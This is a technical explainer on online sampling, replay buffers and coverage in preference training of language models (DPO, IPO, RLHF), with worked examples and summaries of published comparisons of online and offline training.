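# Online sampling and replay buffers in preference training of language models

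## The parts of preference training and the loop that repeats them

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers adjust the model so that people like its answers better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to continue text taken mostly from the web, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write those answers, while preference training only requires a person or another model to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models that followed.

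A developer can collect the answers for those comparisons once, before training starts. The model can also write new answers as it trains, or the developer can store its earlier answers and reuse them. The choice matters because a comparison teaches the model mainly about answers similar to the two being compared. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so it helps to describe it first.

### Pairs, rewards and the penalty for drifting

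Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. This makes the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the reference model to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

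The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the classic pipeline, in which the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer.

Labellers cannot keep up with a model that writes thousands of responses an hour. Most pipelines therefore train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score that predicts human preference. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Every response has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

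$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r(x, y_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 2.1 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method others followed, used 33,000 prompts for this step.

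The policy should then earn high scores without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the objective averages over responses from the current policy, so any scheme that trains on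 other responses either approximates this objective or needs a separate justification.

### Losses that pursue this objective

Reinforcement learning optimizes the objective directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a token more likely when the response is better than a second, learned model predicted, and uses clipping to limit the incentive for large changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second model and compares each response's reward with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. PPO can train on slightly old responses because it weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it.

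Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes another route to the same objective. With the reward held fixed, the best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead. Write $\Delta(y)$ for a response's log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. For the best policy, the reward is then $\beta\,[\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)]$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on preference pairs in which no separate reward model appears:

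$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Each log-ratio measures how much the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Its gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The gradient is scaled by a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly and small when the chosen response's log-ratio is well above the rejected one's.

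Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, so that the gap between the two log-ratios moves towards a fixed target and stops there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, motivate the change with an example in which the reference model finds two responses equally likely but raters always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 100% whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model stops working. IPO settles at 62% for $\tau = 1$ and at 99% for $\tau = 0.1$. Real datasets resemble this example because most contain only one verdict per pair, so a response that 80% of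 raters would choose looks like a unanimous winner.

Neither loss has a term for the source of the two responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage of DPO when the responses are off-policy, meaning that they don't come from the current policy. They add that DPO doesn't guarantee how much lowering the loss will raise the expected reward. A developer can therefore run DPO on almost any pairs, but has to test which ones help.

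### The training loop

A full training loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt. A separate copy of the policy, the generator, usually does this on its own hardware.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Form preference pairs from the scores, for instance the best response against the worst.
5. Optionally, store the responses and their scores in a replay buffer, and fill part of the training batch with older items from it.
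6. Update the policy with a gradient step on the loss. At chosen intervals, copy its new weights to the generator.
7. Optionally, gather new comparisons on recent responses and retrain the reward model.

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta ran such a loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 32 graphics processors to update the model and 8 to generate responses. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an open reward model named Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. They also ran the loop on mathematics problems, where a program that checks the final answer replaced the reward model. This kind of score, called a verifiable reward, also changes step 4. They paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped a prompt when its responses were all correct or all incorrect. A checker makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward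 model and is harder to exploit, so a finding from one setting may not hold in the other.

Some developers keep the reference model frozen for the whole run, while others replace it with a recent policy whenever they update the generator. Replacing it lets the policy change more over the run, because the penalty then measures only the distance from the latest copy.

### Five regimes, one loop

Online, offline, semi-online and iterative training differ in their settings for steps 2 and 5. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of policy updates between successive copies of the weights to the generator. Online training has $s = 1$, so the current policy generates every batch. Offline training has $s = \infty$, so the generator never receives new weights and all the responses can exist before the first update. Semi-online training covers the values in between. Iterative training is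 the semi-online setting with the least frequent copying, in which the policy trains on responses to the whole set of prompts before a new round of generation. Lanchantin and colleagues' WildChat runs used 1,000 prompts, enough for about 32 updates, so a round there would correspond to $s = 32$.

Staleness is the number of updates between the generation of a response and its use. The table gives the range that each regime allows.

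| Regime | Source of the responses | Staleness, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Reference model, other models or people, before training | Up to the length of the run; undefined for outside sources |
| Iterative | The policy at the start of the current round | Up to one round |
| Semi-online | The policy at the last copy to the generator | 0 to $s - 1$ |
| Online | The current policy | 0 |
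| Replayed | The policy at many past moments, mixed | 0 up to the age of the oldest stored item |

Replay can be added to any regime that generates new responses. If half of every batch is new and half comes from the buffer, the policy trains on two responses for each one it generates, a replay ratio of 2. The size of the buffer and the rule for choosing items from it are separate settings.

In published work, the labeller often changes along with the source of the responses. The original DPO recipe used human verdicts on a fixed set of responses, whereas an online run needs a reward model or an AI judge to supply verdicts within seconds. Comparing human-labelled offline data with machine-labelled online data therefore mixes the effects of both changes. Lanchantin and colleagues avoid this by using the same reward model for every value of $s$.

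Offline data also comes from more varied sources than the single row suggests. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the pairs, but they expect most users to download a public dataset generated by another model. In that case, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the unknown source.

### One prompt, from generation to loss

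Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the generator writes four responses, which the reward model scores (the numbers are invented). Response A gives clear steps in the right order and scores 2.1. Response B is correct but padded and scores 1.3. Response C is a single vague sentence and scores 0.4. Response D recommends a hot iron, which would set the stain, and scores −0.6. Pairing the best with the worst makes A the chosen response and D the rejected one. Their scores differ by 2.7, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A to D is $\sigma(2.7)$, or 94%.

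DPO does not use B and C. GRPO would use all four responses. Their mean score is 0.8, so their advantages in the update would be +1.3, +0.5, −0.4 and −1.4.

The DPO loss uses the log-probability of each response in the pair under both the policy and the reference model. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The run is partway through, and the policy has already changed slightly.

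| | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −42.0 | −43.0 | +1.0 |
| D (rejected) | −38.5 | −38.0 | −0.5 |

The gap between the log-ratios is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.15) = 0.621$, slightly below the 0.693 that every pair starts with, when the policy and reference are identical. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.15) = 0.46$, so the pair still contributes substantially to the gradient. At this point the policy assigns the bad answer about 33 times the probability of the good one ($e^{3.5}$), but the DPO loss has already started to fall because it depends on how the policy has changed relative to the reference model, not on absolute probabilities.

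Now suppose the pair goes into a replay buffer and is sampled again 200 updates later. The scores and the verdict are unchanged, as are the reference model's log-probabilities if the reference is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities need recomputing. Suppose they are now −40.0 for A and −55.0 for D. The gap has grown to 20, the loss is 0.127 and the gradient weight is 0.12, about a quarter of what it was. Under DPO, an old pair that the policy has already learned has a weaker effect but still widens the gap. Under IPO with $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, so the same pair would have increased the gap the first time it was used and would reduce it the second time.

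### Win rate

Improvement in a model's answers is usually measured by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed opponent. If the judge picks the trained model on 300 of 500 prompts, its win rate is 60%. The loss is a poor measure of improvement, and so is the reward-model score, because training is designed to raise that score. The judge is normally a strong language model, and Lanchantin and colleagues use two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. A win rate can be interpreted only alongside its opponent, judge and set of prompts, and judges have weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers.

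### Where the parts came from

Experience replay is much older than language models. Lin proposed it in 1992, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and it became standard after DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games in the 2010s. The 2015 version of DQN kept the latest million steps of play. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the common design as a fixed-size buffer in which each new item replaces the oldest and every stored item is equally likely to be selected.

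Replay served two purposes there. It let the network learn from each step more than once, and it broke up runs of nearly identical frames, which make training unstable. The second purpose matters less for language models, where every prompt is a separate episode and a shuffled dataset already supplies variety. The first still matters because generating long responses takes a lot of compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in games, very old items may come from a policy quite unlike the current one, and this drawback applies to language models too.

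RLHF began as an online method. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents in a loop that kept retraining the reward model as new comparisons arrived. DPO, released in May 2023, made offline training common because it requires neither a reward model nor generating text during training. According to Lambert, adoption took a few months, until users discovered that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. In October 2023, the chat model Zephyr-β showed that DPO worked, and Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models later used it too.

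Iterative and fully online versions followed within a year. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) is part of this work and builds on the IPO loss. Lambert, writing in November 2026, still advises most practitioners to start with offline DPO on machine-labelled pairs, although it has performed slightly worse than online reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

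## How the source of the responses changes what the policy learns

DPO can train on preference pairs from any source, but the source determines which differences between responses the pairs can measure. A small example that can be solved exactly shows how.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, so the best response is also the rarest. A developer who samples 100 pairs from this policy can expect about two that contain C and another response, and has a 13% chance of never seeing C.

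Pairs that compare only A and B carry no information about C. With $\beta = 1$, DPO fits such pairs best when the odds of B against A have risen by a factor of $e$, from 0.41 to 1.13. C can have any probability without changing those odds. If every response had its own parameter, gradient descent would not change C's parameter, and C would finish with a probability of about 1.1%. In a real language model the responses share weights, so the update would also raise C's probability if the network represents C more like B, and lower it if the network represents C more like A.

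Now suppose the developer knows all three rewards and can solve the KL-penalised objective exactly. The solution multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If each solution becomes the reference for the next round, the policy develops like this:

| Round | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 50.5% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
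| 2 | 20.7% | 63.2% | 16.1% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 55.2% | 38.2% | 1.32 | 1.59 |

When the current policy writes both responses, the data change along with the policy. C appears beside a different response in 2% of pairs at the start, 9% after one round, 27% after two and 47% after three. The same number of labelled pairs therefore includes over twenty times as many comparisons of this kind after three rounds as at the start.

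### What a new reference changes

Fresh samples account for only part of C's rise. Resetting the reference each round also loosens the tie to the original model, because the exponents add up:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 1/3$ because updating the reference each round changes the target policy. If the reference had stayed fixed, the exact solution would have put C at 4.7% in every round, however fresh the samples, since fresh samples help a developer find the target policy but don't change it.

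If the rounds continue, C reaches 93% after six and 99.9% after ten. This is welcome if C really is the best answer, but harmful if its score of 2 is a reward-model error. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, regard this compounding as a flaw and advise keeping the original model as the reference. They tested this on REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to reward differences and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, REBEL's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.8% to 43.8% over three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a variant that reduces each reward by part of the accumulated drift, the win rate kept rising and reached 44.1%. The difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but at 1.2 points it is small.

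Repeatedly resetting the reference amplifies whatever the reward favours. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially when each solution becomes the next reference. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, so the proof concerns growing self-consistency rather than human preference. In the toy case, one round with this reward, weighted equally with the penalty, would raise A to 85% and cut C to less than 0.02%.

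### A buffer as a mixture of past policies

Drawing from a replay buffer amounts to drawing from a weighted mixture of the policy's earlier versions:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the drawn items that version $k$ generated. With uniform replay over the four policies in the table, 15% of responses are C, compared with 38% when the latest policy generates fresh ones. A, the worst response, makes up 36% of the replayed responses and only 7% of the fresh ones. In a batch that is half fresh and half replayed, 27% of responses are C. These figures assume that the buffer keeps every response. A buffer that stores only the best and worst of each group puts more weight on the extremes.

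The mixture lags behind the policy, but it preserves variety in the responses. A response's probability under the mixture is at least $w_k$ times its probability under any version $k$. With four equal shares, that is at least a quarter of its probability under the version most likely to produce it. Without replay, only about one fresh pair in 380 would contain two different responses after ten rounds, and the rest would contribute nothing to DPO training.

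With unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every reward difference, DPO would learn the same log-ratios from any mixture that includes all three responses. The sampling distribution matters because finite data leave rare comparisons poorly measured, and because improving a limited model's fit in one place can reduce its accuracy in another.

### Coverage and the penalty for drifting

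Reinforcement learning theory treats rare responses as a problem of coverage, which is how well the sampling distribution includes the responses that a better policy would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage with the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, assuming that the reference model generated the offline pairs. Global coverage bounds this ratio by $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy. Local coverage bounds it by $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

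"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO and IPO can't guarantee any performance without global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a reward model. If the learned reward has average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the online method, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ and $C_{\text{loc}}$ are the global and local coverage constants.

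The proof that DPO can fail also uses three responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose the trained policy sets DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, 0.1 too low for both responses in the data. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is as low as it would be for the ideal policy. But the two responses' probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the third response receives the rest. With $\beta = 1$ that is 9.5% of the probability, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 63%. Since the reference model gives the third response a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. An online method averages its penalty over responses from the current policy, so the third response adds to the penalty as soon as the policy generates it.

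DPO can also make good unseen responses more likely. Song and colleagues construct a case in which it lowers the probability of every response in the data and raises that of the best response, which is not in the data. This works because the policy scores responses using shared features, and the data cover those features well enough for the learned differences to apply to the unseen response too.

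The guarantee for online methods requires bounded reward scores, which developers can ensure by clipping. Bounded scores keep the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model below $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest absolute score. For language models this bound is very loose. In the wine-stain example, the reference model gave response A a log-probability of −43. A policy that always wrote A would have a KL divergence of 43 and would make A about $5 \times 10^{18}$ times as likely as the reference model does. With scores between −2 and 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 40, which barely excludes that policy. The theory gives a reason to expect online methods to drift less but can't predict the size of the gain.

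Song and colleagues turned the argument into a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each update computes the DPO loss on offline pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses those responses only to estimate a KL penalty. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels on the new responses, so it is a test of how much new responses help without new preference judgments.

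HyPO and DPO were each used to train Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% at 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% at 2.8 billion, averaged over three runs. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27 at the smaller size and from 69 to 49 at the larger. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training only the last four layers, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still scored below PPO on summaries, so controlling drift explains at most part of the online advantage.

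### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed by the reference model. In the toy case, coverage improved from round to round, and Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) build their theory on that improvement. They study DPO with a fixed reference model, where each round samples new pairs of responses from the latest policy and collects new judgments on them.

Their measure of coverage compares how much the features of responses vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy. The target here is the 38% policy from the table, which a fixed reference and $\beta = 1/3$ would produce. Whether a response is C has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.236 under the target and 0.0099 under the starting policy. The starting policy's coverage number $C$ is therefore at least 24, where 1 would be ideal.

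For any learner that samples only from the starting policy, the squared error can fall no faster than $C/n$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of pairs. An on-policy learner uses its first batch to get closer to the target. Policies near the target cover it better, so the next batch carries more information and brings the policy closer again. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that no longer includes $C$. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, the two approaches need roughly

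$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

pairs, where $R$ limits how far the target can lie from the start. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 on-policy, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The analysis also suggests spending more samples early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

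These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The policy adjusts a linear score on fixed features of each response. A language model changes its features as it trains.
- Some setting of the model reproduces the target policy exactly.
- Verdicts follow the true preference probabilities. With a learned reward model, training converges on the reward model's preferences instead.
- Each batch exceeds a minimum size. Taken literally, the constants in the theorem put it at around ten billion pairs or more for a model with 4,096 features.

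The last condition is far from achievable, yet on-policy DPO improved with ordinary amounts of data. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using scores from a learned reward model. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three passes over fixed pairs reached 41.3%. Their theory explains the direction of this result, but developers can't use it to work out how large a batch they need.

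On-policy sampling also can't find a response that the policy never writes. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 pairs would have had a 0.2% chance of including it. Without an exploration bonus that favours rare responses, the policy can only build on responses it already produces occasionally.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that its responses differ as much as possible in their features. In their theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. The method is impractical for a real language model because the computation runs over every prompt and every possible response. Their result still shows that older data can help when it is chosen for variety, which uniform replay doesn't do.

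### No new human information

Kim and colleagues assume new preference labels for every batch. Most online runs collect no new human labels and instead use a reward model, trained on the original human comparisons, to judge every new response. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it is odd this works. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the reward model can contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons and the network it started from, and offline DPO has access to both.

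They also prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first has no advantage over fitting the policy directly. Without a reference model, DPO trains a classifier that predicts the preferred response, using a response's log-probability as its score. A reward model is the same kind of classifier with an unrestricted score. If the policy and the reward model can express the same set of scores, fitting either one gives the same scores. Optimising a policy against the reward model, with a bonus for randomness, then produces the same policy as direct fitting. A similar result holds with a reference model when the policy model can represent the ideal policies. Neither proof uses coverage. Song and colleagues still find a separation between the two methods because they break this equivalence by bounding the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards.

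The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contradict the idealised result. Offline and online training on TL;DR summaries used the same starting model, human comparisons, DPO loss and hyperparameters, and the reward model started from the same network. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward-model scores formed a pair. GPT-4o compared each trained policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts, and the win rates were averaged over three runs.

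| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not run |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

These runs are only loosely "online", because the policy generated its responses once, before the update, so each run is a single iterative round. The design also changes several things at once. The human comparisons involve summaries from many other models, whereas the new pairs come from the policy itself and contrast the best and worst of 25 attempts.

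Another run in the same paper separates some of these factors. Offline DPO scored 56.8% when the fine-tuned model wrote all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. Training instead on the fine-tuned model's summaries with reward-model labels gave 58.8%, which is about the same, since a score from 600 posts varies by around two points by chance. A further round of training on summaries from the offline DPO model reached 65.2%. Most of the gain came from labelling responses written by an already improved policy, as in the later rounds of the toy case.

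### Judging and generating

Tang and colleagues tested coverage experimentally and concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help, since their labels come from the old comparisons. They considered several other explanations. If extra samples made the optimisation easier, more prompts should help, but nearly tripling the training set raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The advantage also persisted in their runs when both kinds of training used the same penalty, so it probably doesn't come from a stronger tie to the reference model.

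The explanation they couldn't rule out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model sees the finished text. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to know how promising each unfinished text is. For a partial response $y_{\le t}$, that value is

$$q(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

which averages over every way the reference model might finish the text. DPO has to learn this more complicated function directly from the comparisons. Online training first learns the simple function $r$, for which the comparisons may be enough, and then uses computation to turn it into a policy. In effect it searches only among the policies that are best for some simple reward. The comparisons still supply all the human information, and the preference for simple rewards makes better use of it.

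Several results fit this account. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. The online gain also nearly disappeared in two tasks designed to remove the difference in difficulty:

- *Two-word summaries.* With so few tokens, writing is about as easy as judging. An online round on top of offline DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%.
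- *Word overlap.* The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a hidden human summary, so judging requires knowing the text that a perfect writer would produce. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352 with an online round, and to 0.358 with a second offline pass.

Neither task rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the original samples cover the good ones better, and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gain. In the overlap task, the reward model doesn't receive the hidden summary, so its labels are guesses, and unreliable labels would also erase the gain.

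Another explanation is that the two kinds of reward model generalise differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare reward models that have a separate scoring layer with the implicit ones that DPO produces. Even with the same data, loss and starting network, the implicit ones generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper attributes this mainly to their greater reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens. A separate reward model would therefore have an advantage when the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues also found that their separate reward models assigned higher likelihood to human verdicts on held-out comparisons than DPO's implicit ones did (0.593 against 0.526 at 1.4 billion parameters).

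### Which model is too limited

All this favours the separate reward model, but Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that it can also perform worse. They analyse training with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, without assuming that both models can represent what they need to learn. In the table, "RLHF" means training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it.

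| | The reward model can represent the true reward | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it; RLHF may fall short |
| **It can't** | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may fall short, and so may online DPO | Either can win; if both models have the same limits, RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

The bottom row shows why the source of the responses matters even with unlimited data. A limited policy can't get every reward difference right, so it fits the frequent comparisons best. In the toy case, pairs of A and B outnumber pairs of B and C by 70 to 1 at the start. After three rounds, pairs of B and C are nearly six times as common as pairs of A and B. A policy that can represent only one difference accurately would first learn that B beats A, and later that C beats B. Fresh samples don't always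 let DPO match RLHF, though. For the bottom-left case, Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO does worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to narrow the gap.

They checked the orderings on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model as the source of the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The experiments are small, but they suggest that a developer whose reward model is much weaker than the policy has less reason to expect an advantage from RLHF.

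Shi and colleagues find that, with limited data, reward models have a further advantage when human preferences depend on only a few features. In a simplified task with two-token responses, the reward model's error shrinks like $k \log d / n$ and DPO's like $d/n$, where $k$ of the $d$ features matter and $n$ is the number of samples. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. With 4,096 features, 5% of them relevant, DPO's error would be about 2.4 times the reward model's, ignoring constants. The calculation also assumes a training method that looks for sparse solutions, which the standard reward-model loss doesn't do.

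The online DPO in this theory, like that of Kim and colleagues, receives true preferences on each new pair, whereas a reward model trained once has to extrapolate. If it were trained only on pairs of A and B, its score for C would be a guess. With a score of 2, three rounds would bring C to 38%, and with a score of −1, C would fall below 0.01%. Only new comparisons that include C could correct the score, not more samples of C scored by the same reward model.

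## Fixed pairs or fresh ones: what controlled comparisons found

Measuring how much fresh responses help requires two training runs that differ only in the source of the responses. This is hard because an online run usually also uses a new labeller, more computation and different settings. In all the experiments below, the online training signal comes from a learned preference model or an AI judge, not from automatically checked answers.

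### One loss, two sources

The most detailed comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind. It used four public datasets of compared responses: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, the team trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original verdicts. This model then relabelled every pair and replaced human raters for the rest of the experiment, so the team could measure the "true" preference at any point.

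Both arms used the relabelled pairs, the IPO loss and the same starting model. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters was trained directly on the pairs. In the online arm, a second preference model of the same size was trained on the pairs, then used to label pairs of new responses that the policy generated at every update. To compute a win rate, the golden model compared each policy's responses on 2,048 prompts with those of a strong, fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model as the labeller.

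A run can move further from its starting model just by training for longer or with a weaker penalty. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, and compared the online and offline arms at equal KL. This doesn't equalise computation, since the online arm also trains a preference model and generates text.

In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, the usual sign of overoptimization. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness.

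This result is more convincing because two features of the design favoured the offline arm. Its labels came directly from the golden model, which was also the final judge, while the online arm relied on a smaller model that imitated it. Tang and colleagues also tuned the offline arm's settings, trying three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, but used one configuration for all the online runs. That configuration came partly from earlier tuning on the summaries, so the online arm had some benefit from tuning on that dataset but not on the other three.

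### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether the wider coverage of an online run explains the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, with the learned preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved data.

In the original order, the new policy should retrace the online run, since it starts from the same weights and receives the same batches. It did so to within about 0.1% on measures such as the loss, with a slow drift towards the end. Leaving out one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply. The team then shuffled the data, changing only the order of the examples, and most of the online advantage disappeared. Training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the original fixed pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training.

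In the shuffled run, early updates can use responses from a much later policy, which the starting model would almost never write, and late updates can use responses that the policy stopped writing long ago. A replay buffer has only the second problem because it can't contain responses from later policies, so full shuffling is a harsher test than replay.

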